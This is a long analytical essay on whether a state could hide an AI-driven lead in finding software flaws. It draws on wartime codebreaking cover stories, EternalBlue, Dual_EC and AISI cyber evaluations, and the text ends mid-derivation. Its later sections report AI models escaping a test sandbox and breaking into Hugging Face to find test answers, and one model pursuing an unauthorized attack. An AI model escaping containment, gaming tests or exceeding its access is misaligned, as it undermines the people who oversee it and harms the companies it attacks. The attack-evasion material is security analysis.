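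### Monitored computers and unmonitored routers

An exploit's visibility also depends on where the attacker uses it. Many organizations install endpoint detection and response (EDR) software on their laptops and servers, where it records the programs that run and flags suspicious behavior. Most routers, firewalls and remote-access gateways can't run EDR. These devices also have little storage, so investigators may find few traces even when they know which one to examine.

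State espionage groups have concentrated on these devices. Just over half of the zero-day exploitation that Google attributed to such groups in 2025 involved security appliances and other equipment at the edge of networks. Google identified 14 zero-days in edge devices that year, but Charrier and colleagues say the figure is probably too low because defenders have such a poor view of the devices.

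A router is also a good place to intercept data. Kutscher reports that intruders have used the devices' own traffic-recording functions to collect passwords and other sensitive data passing through. They could then gather intelligence without moving on to staff computers, where EDR might have caught them. Once the intruders are in place, the operation closely resembles passive interception, except that they had to break into the router first and must get the data out again. Either step may show up in traffic that another machine records.

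Mandiant says the software that runs many virtual computers on one physical machine is another blind spot, because it often doesn't support EDR. Some intruders also delete logs. Mandiant advises organizations to send logs immediately to a separate, central store and to set an alarm for when a device stops sending them.

A flaw in the browser on a well-run ministry's laptops and a flaw in its network gateway may be equally secret when a service finds them, but the gateway flaw will probably stay secret longer once the service starts using it. This is a problem for defenders, especially since many of these gateways are old or unsupported and so hard to patch.

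### Whether AI makes intruders easier or harder to see

In a large organization, the evidence of an attack is often in a log that nobody has had time to read. Wesemann's answer to Heartbleed was to compare two existing logs, but a person had to think of the comparison and do it. AI could make such comparisons continuously for every machine that keeps records. This is a good reason to expect detection to improve, though there is little direct evidence yet. Organizations found 52% of intrusions themselves in 2025, up from 43% in 2024. Mandiant reports that security teams already use AI, but doesn't credit AI with this increase.

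In May 2026, Google discovered that a criminal group had used AI to find a software flaw and had built a zero-day exploit for it. The group planned to use the exploit on a large scale, but Google alerted the software's maker first, according to The Next Web. So finding a flaw with AI doesn't guarantee that its use will stay secret. However, this group had a record of mass attacks, which attract attention, and a state that wanted to read one ministry's mail would behave very differently.

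AI can also help the intruder. Michael Sulmeyer, a former US defense official, told ChinaTalk that attackers may benefit most from AI when trying to stay inside a network. An intruder has to learn what normal activity looks like on an unfamiliar system, blend in with it and adapt when it changes, which is hard for a person to do remotely.

Real attacks already show early signs of this. Kutscher describes two kinds of malware, PROMPTFLUX and PROMPTSTEAL, that query a language model while they are running in order to evade detection. This is a risk for the attacker if the model belongs to an AI company, because the queries travel over the network and the company may keep a record of them. A state could avoid leaving that record with a company by running its own model, but malware that queried the model from inside the target's network would still create traffic.

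These techniques probably had little effect on the 2025 figures. Mandiant does not regard 2025 as the year when AI directly caused breaches, and it attributes the rise in median detection time from 11 to 14 days largely to more long-running cases involving spies and North Korean workers. Those investigations also predate Mythos Preview and the stronger models that followed, so we can't use them to judge how well an AI operator could hide in late 2026.

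Small changes by attackers or defenders could greatly affect how many attacks are caught. In the invented 32-step attack, defenders with a 2% chance of noticing each step caught 48% of attacks. They would catch only 28% if an AI operator cut that chance to 1%, and 73% if AI monitoring raised it to 4%. Nobody has published measurements showing which of these figures is closest for a skilled state attacker.

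The effect of AI will probably vary across a network. On laptops and servers with EDR, defenders have detailed records, and AI can help them read far more of these than their staff could. On a router that keeps few records, even an excellent AI monitor has little to analyze. A state with a hidden AI lead would therefore have good reason to search for flaws in routers and gateways first. Defenders can make that less attractive by recording the traffic around these devices and keeping the records for more than the usual 90 days, so they can still find an attack after someone learns what to look for.

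## Ask what a discovered attack gives away

A ministry that finds an intruder in its mail server learns that somebody attacked it. If its investigators also recover the exploit, they learn which flaw the attacker used. They still don't know whether the attacker found that flaw with an AI system better than anyone else's, bought it from a broker, or got lucky.

The attacker loses something different with each of these discoveries. A ministry that knows only about the intruder can rebuild the server and change its passwords, which ends one operation. A software maker that learns of the flaw can fix it for every customer. A government that learns of a rival's lead can act before it knows of any specific flaw, by searching its own software, taking its most sensitive networks off the internet and paying for a competing system.

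A target can also discover an attack, a flaw or a lead without discovering the other two. Investigators who arrive after the logs have expired may know about an attack but not the flaw it used. Mozilla learned of the table overflow in Firefox without any sign that anyone had used it. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the world learned of a lead while most of the flaws the model had found were still secret and nobody had suffered an attack.

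### Cover stories for Ultra

Britain could read German messages without Germany noticing, but acting on them risked revealing that it had broken the code. If Britain read that a tanker would leave Naples at dawn and had bombers waiting for it at noon, a German officer might ask how the British knew.

*The Influence of ULTRA in the Second World War* (Hinsley, 1993), a talk by a Bletchley Park veteran who became the official historian of British wartime intelligence, describes how commanders in the Mediterranean kept their attacks from revealing the codebreaking. Before they attacked a supply ship bound for North Africa, an aircraft or submarine had to sight it and send a radio report that the enemy would intercept. The crew did not know why they had been sent there. At some stages of the campaign, British forces sank 40% to 60% of the ships on that route. The Germans and Italians concluded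 that Britain had 400 submarines in the area and a huge reconnaissance force on Malta, when it had only 25 submarines and three aircraft.

A declassified review by the board that oversaw American communications intelligence (USCIB), *US and UK Policies and Practices in the Dissemination of COMINT*, puts reconnaissance first among five ways to disguise codebreaking. Officers could also pass the information on as a prisoner's statement or an agent's report, which they sometimes invented. They could credit it to a less valuable source, such as a simple code that the enemy would not much mind losing, or put the conclusion in a general intelligence summary without naming the source. Finally, they could word orders so that a captured copy would reveal nothing, never giving the exact time, date or place of an enemy operation.

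Early in the war, Britain gave officials its best decrypted messages disguised as secret agents' reports. Some officials who didn't know the real source threw them away because they assumed the agents were making things up.

Britain's codebreaking was harder to hide in the Atlantic. At first Britain used the decrypted messages mainly to steer convoys around U-boats, and a reconnaissance flight can't explain why a convoy fails to appear. Hinsley notes that the number of U-boats at sea was rising while the number of convoys they saw was falling. Britain therefore encouraged a different explanation by telling its pilots that, if the Germans captured and questioned them, they should describe a miraculous radar that could detect a submerged U-boat from hundreds of miles away.

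### What the German navy concluded

In September 1941, a British submarine turned up in a remote bay in the Cape Verde Islands where three U-boats were meeting. The German navy reviewed its ciphers the following month and found no problem, according to *The German Navy Evaluates Its Cryptographic Security, October 1941* (Mulligan, 1985).

By August 1943 the German navy had much better evidence. An agent in the US Navy Department, whom German intelligence considered its best in Washington, reported that the Allies were currently reading the orders sent to U-boats, according to Meyer's *Der Fall WICHER*, an NSA history. The German navy's staff also noticed that Allied forces were appearing at one U-boat meeting place after another. They accepted that the Allies had almost certainly read U-boat messages for a short time that year. But they decided this was possible only if somebody had captured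 or betrayed all the key material, so they missed the most important fact, that the Allies could work out new keys themselves.

The Germans' worst scare came in March 1944. The Allies had caught two supply ships in the Indian Ocean within a month, and a U-boat commander who saw the second one sink radioed that "presumably provisionings have been systematically compromised." *German Fears of the Compromise of Their Naval Cipher*, a history by the American codebreakers who were reading this traffic, reports that within 48 hours headquarters began sending the U-boats emergency settings based on the names of crew members, whom it identified only by their service numbers. The change was designed to stop an enemy who had stolen the key lists but didn't know the names, rather than codebreakers, who didn't need the lists.

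The Americans then tried to see the evidence as Germany would. Between September 1943 and March 1944, U-boats had reported Allied forces at 21 of 48 major meetings. The pattern was irregular enough for Germany to blame on patrols, except perhaps in the southern Indian Ocean, where patrols were rare. A German investigation of the two sinkings apparently concluded that both could be explained by direction-finding, which locates a radio transmitter by taking bearings from several stations.

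Another incident that month shows how hard it was to rule out direction-finding. German codebreakers read a very accurate Allied estimate of one U-boat's position. The U-boat's commander said that as far as he knew, the Allies had never seen him. The Allies had in fact deciphered a radio message he sent on March 24, but a good set of bearings on that transmission could have produced the same estimate.

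In *Search for Security*, Ratcliff harshly criticizes the German investigators for using flawed methods and refusing to seriously consider rather obvious signs. Some of that criticism relies on hindsight, because Allied radar really had improved, and once it moved to centimeter wavelengths, the U-boats' warning receivers no longer helped them. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *Technical Intelligence from Allied Communications Intelligence* describes a long and desperate German search for the cause of the Allied successes that followed. Because radar did explain some of the losses, the investigators could more easily explain away the rest.

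Even proof that Enigma had been broken did not make the Germans stop trusting it. In 1939 they captured documents showing that Poland had read Enigma messages before the war. They improved their procedures in 1940 and, as Meyer recounts, assumed they had fixed the weakness.

But Germany's false explanations did not fully protect the Allies. Because Germany feared that its keys had been stolen, it later began to give individual U-boats their own ciphers. Breaking one of these ciphers took as much work as breaking a new month of ordinary Enigma traffic, and the Allies solved only two, in April 1945. If the war had gone on, Germany might have shut the Allies out of much of the U-boat traffic while still being wrong about how they had been reading it.

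The Allies did better when their own codes were broken. They established in May 1943 that Germany was reading their Naval Cipher No. 3, and introduced a replacement on June 10, according to *Compromise of Allied Codes and Ciphers by German Naval Communication Intelligence*. They had the advantage, which Germany lacked, of being able to read what German headquarters told its U-boats. German rules required any message using information from codebreaking to hide the source. OP-20-G's *German Naval Communication Intelligence*, a history by the US Navy's codebreaking unit, says that if Germany had followed those rules more carefully, the Allies might never have proved anything. Because their proof came from the codebreaker's own messages, an analyst looking for a rival's hidden lead should study what the rival writes and says as well as its attacks.

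### Why an exploit is harder to disguise

A German officer who learned that Britain had read one of his messages could not have used that message to read British ones. At most, he would have gained the idea that Britain's own cipher machine, Typex, might be readable too, since it worked on similar principles to Enigma. Meyer notes that German codebreakers excused their failure against Typex by arguing that Enigma was unreadable. Learning that Enigma had been read might have sent them back to Typex, but they would still have had to invent a method of attack.

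An exploit is different, because a ministry that records its network traffic may have a copy of the exact input the attacker used to break into its server. Its engineers can replay that input on a test machine, find the faulty code and report it to the software's maker. Instead of reporting the flaw, a less friendly government can use the same input to attack someone else.

When a reconnaissance aircraft appeared before a ship was sunk, the enemy could fully explain the loss without suspecting its cipher. A cover story can't protect an exploit in the same way. An attacker can lie about who sent it or where it came from, but anyone who captures a working copy can find the flaw it uses.

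### EternalBlue

EternalBlue was an NSA exploit for the part of Windows that shares files between computers. When Windows converted a list of file attributes from an old format to a newer one, it could get the list's length wrong because it updated only half of the number that stored the length. An attacker could send an oversized list, make Windows copy more data than it had set aside space for, and use the overflow to take control of the computer. The victim didn't have to click on anything. Former officials told The Washington Post that the NSA had used EternalBlue for more than five years.

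The Shadow Brokers began publishing the NSA's hacking tools in August 2016. The NSA warned Microsoft about the flaw that one of the tools, EternalBlue, exploited, and Microsoft released a patch in March 2017. The Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue on April 14.

Less than a month later, on May 12, North Korean hackers released WannaCry, a program that used EternalBlue to copy itself between Windows computers, locked their files and demanded payment. It reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted roughly a third of England's hospital trusts. It slowed only after a British researcher registered a web address that the program checked before locking files.

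NotPetya followed on June 27. Russia's military intelligence service put it into an update for Ukrainian accounting software, and from there it spread to companies around the world. It used EternalBlue, a related NSA exploit called EternalRomance, and passwords it found on infected machines. Axios' *China-linked group used NSA hacking tools before they leaked* (2019) says WannaCry and NotPetya each did billions of dollars in damage. *The Story of Jian* (Itkin and Cohen, 2021) gives a much lower figure for WannaCry, in the hundreds of millions. Ben Buchanan told ChinaTalk that NotPetya probably cost more than $10 billion. EternalBlue caused only part of that damage, since the stolen passwords also let NotPetya into patched computers.

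EternalBlue is good evidence of what other people can do with an exploit once they have it, but it doesn't show that using an exploit reveals it. The Shadow Brokers had somehow obtained the NSA's own files, so they could publish tools that no victim had noticed. A victim who records an attack gets only what the attacker sent. If an intelligence service knows of 40 flaws and uses three against a ministry, a perfect recording exposes those three, while a stolen archive could expose all 40.

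### Tools that rivals copied

A closer example of an attack giving away a weapon became public in 2019. Symantec's *Buckeye* reports that Buckeye, a hacking group linked to China, was using a version of an NSA backdoor called DoublePulsar by March 31, 2016, more than a year before the Shadow Brokers published it. The first known target was in Hong Kong, and an hour later the group attacked a school or university in Belgium.

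Buckeye installed the backdoor with its own tool, Bemstour, rather than with EternalBlue. Bemstour combined two Windows flaws. The first, which EternalRomance and another NSA exploit also used, let an attacker corrupt the computer's memory. The second revealed how that memory was laid out, so that the corruption would land in the right place. Buckeye had found the second flaw itself, which Lechtik and Grossman (2019), in *UPSynergy*, take as a sign of the group's technical skill. In March 2017 Microsoft fixed the first flaw, but the second stayed open for another two years.

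Symantec doesn't know how Buckeye got the American tools, but it thinks the group may have rebuilt them from network traffic recorded during an NSA attack. Buckeye's copy of DoublePulsar worked on newer versions of Windows than the one the Shadow Brokers published, and it had an extra layer of disguise that may have come from the original developers. These differences suggest that Buckeye did not get it from the same files. Buckeye also never used the NSA's program for managing its tools, which would make sense if the group had seen the tools in use but had never been inside the NSA's systems. Symantec considered an insider or a badly protected NSA server a less likely source. Scoop's *Buckeye group used Equation Group tools pre-Shadow Brokers* reproduces a press release in which Symantec said it had never before seen a group recover unknown exploits used against it and turn them on others.

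Itkin and Cohen, of the security company Check Point, found a second case. By 2013, the hacking group that researchers believe is part of the NSA had an exploit called EpMe, which gives full control of a Windows computer to an intruder who has already got in. Another Chinese group, APT31, copied EpMe in 2014 and was using its version, which Itkin and Cohen call Jian, by 2015. This time, Itkin and Cohen have strong evidence that APT31 had the American files and did not rebuild the exploit from traffic.

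The copy contained a clue to its origin. Jian collected a long description of the victim's version of Windows but used only three items from it, as if somebody had cut Jian's code out of a larger toolkit. When Itkin and Cohen searched for other programs that contained Jian's internal table, they found two of the NSA files that the Shadow Brokers had published.

The NSA also lost the use of its original exploit, EpMe, because APT31's copy was discovered. Security staff at the American defense company Lockheed Martin caught the copy, Jian, and reported it to Microsoft, which patched the flaw in March 2017. EpMe then stopped working on every updated computer, although nobody had caught the NSA using it. Once a rival has the same exploit, a service can also lose it through the rival's carelessness.

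Microsoft correctly blamed a Chinese group for using the exploit. The exploit's American origin came out only in 2021, and only because the Shadow Brokers had published something to compare it with. For four years, defenders knew about the attack and the flaw but were wrong about who had the skill to find the flaw. Anyone who measures a rival's ability by counting the exploits it uses could make the same mistake.

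### Juniper's firewalls

A rival can sometimes also gain control of secret access to enciphered messages, if the access depends on a weakness that somebody built in. The best example involves firewalls from the American company Juniper Networks, which organizations used to encipher traffic between their offices.

The firewalls made their keys with Dual_EC, a random-number generator that the NSA had helped write and the US government had approved as a standard. Dual_EC uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, a set of points that can be added together under special rules. At each step, the generator takes a secret number s, outputs most of the digits of sQ (s copies of Q added together), and uses sP to make its next secret number. There is no known practical way to recover s from sQ.

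Suppose somebody knows a number d for which P = dQ. They see part of sQ in the output, try each possibility for the few missing digits, and multiply the result by d. Since d × sQ = s × dQ = sP, this gives them the generator's next secret number, and they can predict everything it will produce, including keys. Whoever chooses Q can make sure they know d, and nobody else has a practical way to find it. Two Microsoft engineers pointed this out publicly in 2007.

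Juniper said that it used its own Q and that a second generator scrambled Dual_EC's output before anyone outside could see it. But its code skipped the second generator because of a programming error. In 2012, somebody broke into Juniper's systems and replaced its Q with another. Juniper found the change only in December 2015. For about three years, whoever knew the matching d could have deciphered traffic they had recorded from updated firewalls, without sending anything to the firewalls.

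Nobody has shown that anyone knew the secret number for Juniper's original Q. If somebody did, the intruder took over their access and locked them out by changing a single constant. This is an exception to the rule that codebreaking leaves the victim with no weapon, but it applies only to planted weaknesses. Nobody in Germany could have turned Enigma into a source of British secrets by changing one number. Crypto AG's rigged machines were more vulnerable to this, at least until the company gave each country its own variant.

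### Stuxnet's four zero-days

The way an attack works sometimes reveals something about the attacker. In June 2010, a small Belarusian antivirus company found a program, now called Stuxnet, on computers in Iran. It had been changing the speed of the centrifuges Iran used to enrich uranium, which damaged them, while showing operators normal readings. Until then, Iranian engineers had reportedly blamed bad parts and their own mistakes, unaware that they were under attack.

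Stuxnet used four Windows zero-days. Criminals rarely used even one in a single program, so analysts quickly concluded that a state was responsible. They also had other evidence, including digital certificates stolen from two Taiwanese companies and code written with detailed knowledge of the centrifuges' controllers. Microsoft patched all four flaws by the end of 2010. In 2012, The New York Times reported that the United States and Israel had built Stuxnet together.

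The four zero-days were good evidence that the attackers had money and patience, but weaker evidence that they were ahead of others in finding flaws. A security magazine had described one of the flaws in 2009, and a criminal program had used another in 2008, but Microsoft had not fixed either. The attackers could have learned of both without discovering anything themselves.

### What a burst of new flaws would show

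Suppose investigators catch a rival state using five zero-days in five unrelated products in one year. Each relies on an interaction between distant parts of a program that human researchers had missed for a decade. An analyst might reasonably suspect that the rival has a powerful system for finding flaws. But the rival could also have bought the flaws from brokers, copied them from another service as APT31 did, or found them with skilled staff and a model that anyone can use. The German navy also had several explanations to choose from, and some of them were partly true.

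The more often other explanations would produce the five flaws, the less those flaws should change the analyst's mind. Suppose the analyst starts out thinking there is a 5% chance that the rival has a hidden lead, and that a state with a lead would produce such a burst in 60% of years. If a state without a lead would produce one in only 10% of years, the burst should raise the analyst's estimate to 24%. If public models have become so good that a state without a lead would produce one in 40% of years, the estimate should rise only to about 7%. These numbers are invented, but the direction is right. As public models improve, a burst of deep flaws becomes less surprising from a state without a lead, so a state with a lead can more easily hide it.

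Some attacks would be stronger evidence of a hidden AI advantage. The sinkings in the Indian Ocean alarmed the German navy because patrols were unlikely there. The equivalent for software might be an exploit for a program that only one ministry uses, since brokers would have little reason to stock it. Another would be a series of exploits that each appear within days of a new version and target code introduced in that version. A better private model also becomes more likely if the best public models repeatedly miss the flaws when an analyst tests them on the same code, though a team of exceptional researchers could still have found them.

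The owner of a finding system can make all of this harder. It can use flaws that public models could also have found, and keep the stranger ones for targets that justify the risk. Where a target has not installed patches, it can attack through old, published flaws, much as wartime officers credited their information to a less valuable source. It can also buy a few exploits so that its tools seem to come from several suppliers. These precautions might hide the lead for years, but they would not protect a flaw that the owner had already used against a ministry that was recording its traffic.

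A single victim is also unlikely to notice the pattern. Even the German navy's staff, who had the reports from all 48 U-boat meetings, drew the wrong conclusion. The five ministries and companies in the invented example might each know of only one exploit and have their own reasons to keep quiet. A software maker, a large security company or a national cybersecurity agency that collected all five would have a much better chance of recognizing an attacker's lead, so victims have a good reason to share the exploits they recover.

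## Ask whether the AI system that finds flaws can stay secret

An intelligence service that loses an exploit to a patch can look for another, as long as it still has the AI system that finds flaws. That system is the closest match to Ultra, but it would give a lasting secret advantage only if rivals did not know about it and could not build one as good.

### What the owner would have to hide

Bletchley Park is good evidence that a large operation can stay hidden. About 9,000 people worked there and at its outstations by early 1945, and Germany still did not find out. But John Cairncross, who worked at Bletchley Park in 1942 and 1943, gave decrypted messages to the Soviet Union.

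The owner of an AI system has to protect the model, the computers that run it, the staff and the results. The model is a very large file of numbers, and anyone who copies it and has suitable computers gets a working system for finding flaws.

The computers are harder to hide. A leading model needs thousands of specialized chips and a lot of electricity, and a large data center is visible from the air, so rivals can roughly estimate how much AI computing power a country has. They can't tell what the computers are doing, because the building looks the same whether its chips are used to answer customers' questions or to search a browser for flaws. Researchers publish papers and change employers, so outsiders often know who could build a system that finds flaws. They see what the system has found only when its owner reports the flaws or uses them.

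### How quickly OpenAI matched Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company had already spent a few weeks using the model to find flaws, and many of its partners had been using it for several weeks. Anthropic gave access to 11 named partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organizations. It had also discussed the model's offensive and defensive abilities with US officials.

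Anthropic restricted the model but publicized what it could do. It published a 244-page account of the model, its first for a model it wasn't selling, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. For many flaws that software makers had not yet fixed, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the details. Attackers can't work out the details from the hash, but once Anthropic publishes them, anyone can check that they match and confirm what the company knew in April.

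OpenAI released GPT-5.5 the same month without restricting it to selected partners. Schneier (2026), in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*, pointed out in May that tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had found it comparable to Mythos. But one model could have been much better than the other without the tests showing it, because both reached the top of the scale. The tests included six tasks that would take a human expert at least eight hours each, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and on the sixth once AISI removed a limit on how much text the model could process.

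AISI's simulated corporate network was a harder test. GPT-5.5 completed the attack in three of ten attempts, as did the first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten and finished a second simulation that no model had finished before. The second simulation suggests that Anthropic was still somewhat ahead, though the difference between three and six could easily be luck.

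OpenAI can't have built GPT-5.5 in response to the announcement, because training and testing such a model takes months. OpenAI must have been close to matching Mythos Preview's ability while that model was still private. If Anthropic had said nothing, it would have had about the same lead over OpenAI, and software makers would have had less warning.

Two companies probably made the same jump at nearly the same time because neither needed a specialized technique. Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's hacking ability to its general skill at writing and reasoning about code, which every leading AI company is trying to improve. Bletchley Park's methods were far more specialized, so a country in the 1940s could become much better at engineering without learning how to read Enigma.

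Anthropic has also widened access to its models. Since October 6, security professionals have been able to apply for one of three levels of access to its cyber models, including Mythos 5.1. In April, only about 50 organizations could use a predecessor of that model.

### How far behind Chinese models are

Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, a figure people often cite, with a range of 4 to 14 months. Its data run to December 2025, and its index measures general ability, of which finding flaws is only a part.

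The size of the gap also depends on how one measures it, as the blogger scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* Suppose American models score 140 in January and 150 in March, and a Chinese model scores 145 in June. The Chinese model is five months behind if one counts from the January model, which it has passed, but three months behind if one counts from the March model, which it hasn't matched. Both figures leave out unreleased models.

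AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) gives the best estimate of how far open-weight models lag in hacking ability specifically. It puts the lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten for most of 2025. The estimate is based on GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.AI released in June. GLM-5.2 did about as well on short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older, but on simulated networks it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older.

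Both of those Claude models are older than Mythos Preview, so the estimate doesn't show how long Chinese companies need to match the jump of April 2026. If the lag stayed the same, a model equal to Mythos Preview would have become available for anyone to download between August and November.

In July, the best Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, was still well short of that. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested it a week after its release. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that they asked it to build exploits for 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code. It never managed to run commands of its choice, while the best models did so for an average of 20 flaws. On the simulated corporate network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the attack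 once in ten attempts, a little over three months after Anthropic announced the first model that could complete it.

Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that Kimi K3 typically matched the leading American models on general benchmarks or trailed only them, although he suspected that it was less robust than its scores implied. An analyst who relied on those benchmarks would have missed much of the American lead in building exploits. General scores are therefore a poor way to estimate how good a rival's system is at finding flaws, even when the rival publishes them.

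The gap may have widened since then. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Z.AI is behind schedule on its next flagship model, which may not appear until 2027. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses access to computing power abroad. A US rule that took effect on November 19 restricts that access. Ahmed (2026) writes in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag may be up to nine months.

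The delays are also caused by American companies getting better at preventing distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. On September 8, three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale, according to Santage's *NSA Names Six Chinese AI Labs Distilling US Frontier Models* (2026). In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) divide China's AI capability into what its companies could do alone and what they get from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips and other means.

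That distinction helps the case for a hidden lead, because nobody can distill a model they cannot query. If a government kept its flaw-finding system to itself, its lead over China could last longer than the gaps between public models suggest. But Chinese companies could still learn from the best American models on sale, which would limit how far behind they fell.

### The Five Eyes warning

On June 22, 2026, the heads of the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, jointly warned that they expected the newest AI models to transform both attack and defense. They wrote that "the timeline is not years, it is months," according to the NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026). *Leaders of Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Call to Action* (2026), published by New Zealand's NCSC, attributes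 the danger to AI's ability to find and exploit flaws at unprecedented speed and scale.

The signatories included the cybersecurity director of the NSA and the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ, the successor to Bletchley Park. They signed even though the NSA and GCHQ collect foreign intelligence and might have been expected to keep quiet about a new way into other countries' computers. Saying nothing would have left their own side less prepared, because their countries' hospitals, banks and ministries use the same browsers and operating systems as their rivals do.

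The agencies urged organizations to patch faster, replace unsupported equipment and plan for break-ins. They did not disclose what AI systems they had or whether they had used any against foreign targets. Intelligence agencies can therefore say publicly that a capability exists and still keep their own use of it secret.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The next month, an AI system accidentally revealed its own abilities. OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack, in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. Some got out and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for answers to the test. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had never planned to release, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

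Hugging Face detected the intruders, stopped them and disclosed the attack on July 16. OpenAI's security team got an alert on July 19, linked it to the Hugging Face attack the next day, and publicly admitted OpenAI's involvement on July 21. Hugging Face did not need an equally advanced model to catch OpenAI's. It responded to the attack using a Chinese AI model run on its own computers, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI models escaped containment, hacked major AI application library* (2026).

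The incident revealed that OpenAI had a model it called "even more capable" than GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI, 2026), then its best-known model. It also showed that AI could break into a real company without seeing its source code. The models lost the use of some flaws they had found, because OpenAI reported those flaws to the software's makers.

No codebreaking machine could have exposed its own existence this way. A bombe could not send anything to Germany, but an AI system that finds flaws must be able to attack computers to check its exploits. The owner may also be slow to notice. One team at OpenAI saw models reach the internet without permission in late May, almost two months before the company understood what was happening.

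The day before its admission, OpenAI had described a separate escape, in which an unreleased model left its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). In October, AISI published an investigation into why Claude Mythos 5 had pursued an unauthorized attack during one of the institute's tests.

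A government trying to hide its system would probably be more careful. It could run the model on computers with no outside connection and have people carry the results out by hand, though it would then have to test exploits on copies of the target's software. OpenAI also chose to publicly link the attack to its own models. Hugging Face had already announced that an AI agent was responsible, but an intelligence agency in OpenAI's position could have stayed silent about whose agent it was. An escape is therefore likely to reveal that somebody has a powerful system, but less likely to reveal who has it.

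### Unreleased models as hidden leads

The same incident is also the best evidence that a lead can be hidden. OpenAI began training the model and several others in May and June, and the public learned about the model only because it attacked another company. If the test environment had contained the model, OpenAI might never have mentioned it.

The hidden lead was probably small. OpenAI describes the model as similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, and copies of Sol reproduced one of the exploits used against Hugging Face. In August, OpenAI predicted that many other companies' models, including open-source ones, would soon have comparable abilities. OpenAI was explaining an embarrassing failure and had some reason to make its model seem less exceptional, but the record of GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview supports the prediction.

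A model can also improve without a change of name. In AISI's tests, a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded twice as often as the earlier one on the simulated corporate network. An analyst who waits for a company to announce a new product could miss an improvement of that size.

Companies have reasons to announce what they have built. They want customers and investors, and Anthropic needed other companies' help to fix the flaws its model found. An intelligence agency has none of these reasons. GCHQ kept quiet about its discovery of public-key cryptography even after American researchers published the same idea, and it could do the same with an AI model.

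An agency that wanted its own flaw-finding system, however, would have to compete with AI companies for the same chips and researchers. More likely, a government would quietly get early access to a company's unreleased model, perhaps with fewer restrictions than paying customers have. The company's staff would know about the model, and another company might be only weeks from matching it.

Countries without large AI data centers could not build a system equal to the leading one, however much they knew about it, so a long lead over them is more plausible than one over China or between American companies. But they can download models that others have released. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones in general ability from January to May 2026. As long as Chinese companies keep releasing strong models for free, a country with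 modest computing power can stay close behind the leaders, though it will be able to search less software for flaws.

### What could realistically stay hidden

AI's ability to find serious flaws in well-tested software is already public knowledge. A company or government might hide the next big jump in that ability for weeks or months, but is unlikely to hide it for years, because several companies are pursuing the same general skills and at least one will probably sell the result.

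The size of a lead is much easier to hide. Public models set a minimum for a state's capability, because it can use anything its companies sell and anything it can download, but nobody outside knows how much better its private models are. Even a lead of a few months could be valuable. In February, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks AI could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a system seven months ahead could handle tasks almost three times as long. The leads that became public in 2026 lasted weeks or months. A much larger secret lead is possible, but its owner would have had to find a way to improve AI that every company missed, using chips and staff that rivals could partly count.

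A government's use of its system could stay secret longest. None of the public events of 2026 revealed which foreign networks any government had searched or entered with AI's help. Ultra was also this kind of secret. Germany knew that Britain had codebreakers working on its messages, but not how often they succeeded or what Britain did as a result. An analyst should assume that a capable rival has at least the best model it can buy or download, and quite possibly one several months ahead of that, and should not take the rival's silence as evidence that the model isn't being used.

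## Calculate what a hidden advantage is worth and how long it lasts

A government that secretly uses AI to find software flaws still has to decide when to exploit each one. Attacking now may expose the flaw, but waiting gives software makers and rivals time to find it themselves. The political scientist Robert Axelrod turned this choice into a calculation, which we can also use to compare an exploit with a broken cipher.

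### When to use a secret

*The Rational Timing of Surprise* (Axelrod, 1979) considers anything a government can use to surprise a rival, including double agents, new weapons and cracked codes. Using such a secret risks revealing it, so the owner may want to save it for something more important. Axelrod illustrates this with a die game in which waiting costs money. On average, a player who uses the surprise on the first roll wins $7, one who waits for a three or higher wins $8.25, and one who waits for a six loses $3.

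Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, adapted the calculation to software exploits. The owner can keep using the secret for as long as it works, and makes a new decision each year. The calculation needs five quantities:

- *s*, the stakes, is what the owner would gain by using the secret this year. The owner knows this year's stakes but only the odds for future years.
- *T*, the threshold, is the lowest stakes at which the owner will use it.
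- *S*, stealth, is the chance that the secret still works next year if the owner uses it now.
- *P*, persistence, is the chance that it still works next year if the owner leaves it unused.
- *w*, the discount, is how much a gain next year is worth compared with the same gain today. Axelrod and Iliev use 0.9.

The value of the secret, *V*, is then:

V = Pr(s ≥ T) × (E[s | s ≥ T] + wSV) + Pr(s < T) × wPV

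The first part covers years when the stakes reach the threshold. The owner collects the average stakes of such years, E[s | s ≥ T], and still has the secret next year with probability S. The second part covers years when the owner waits and keeps the secret with probability P. Solving for V gives:

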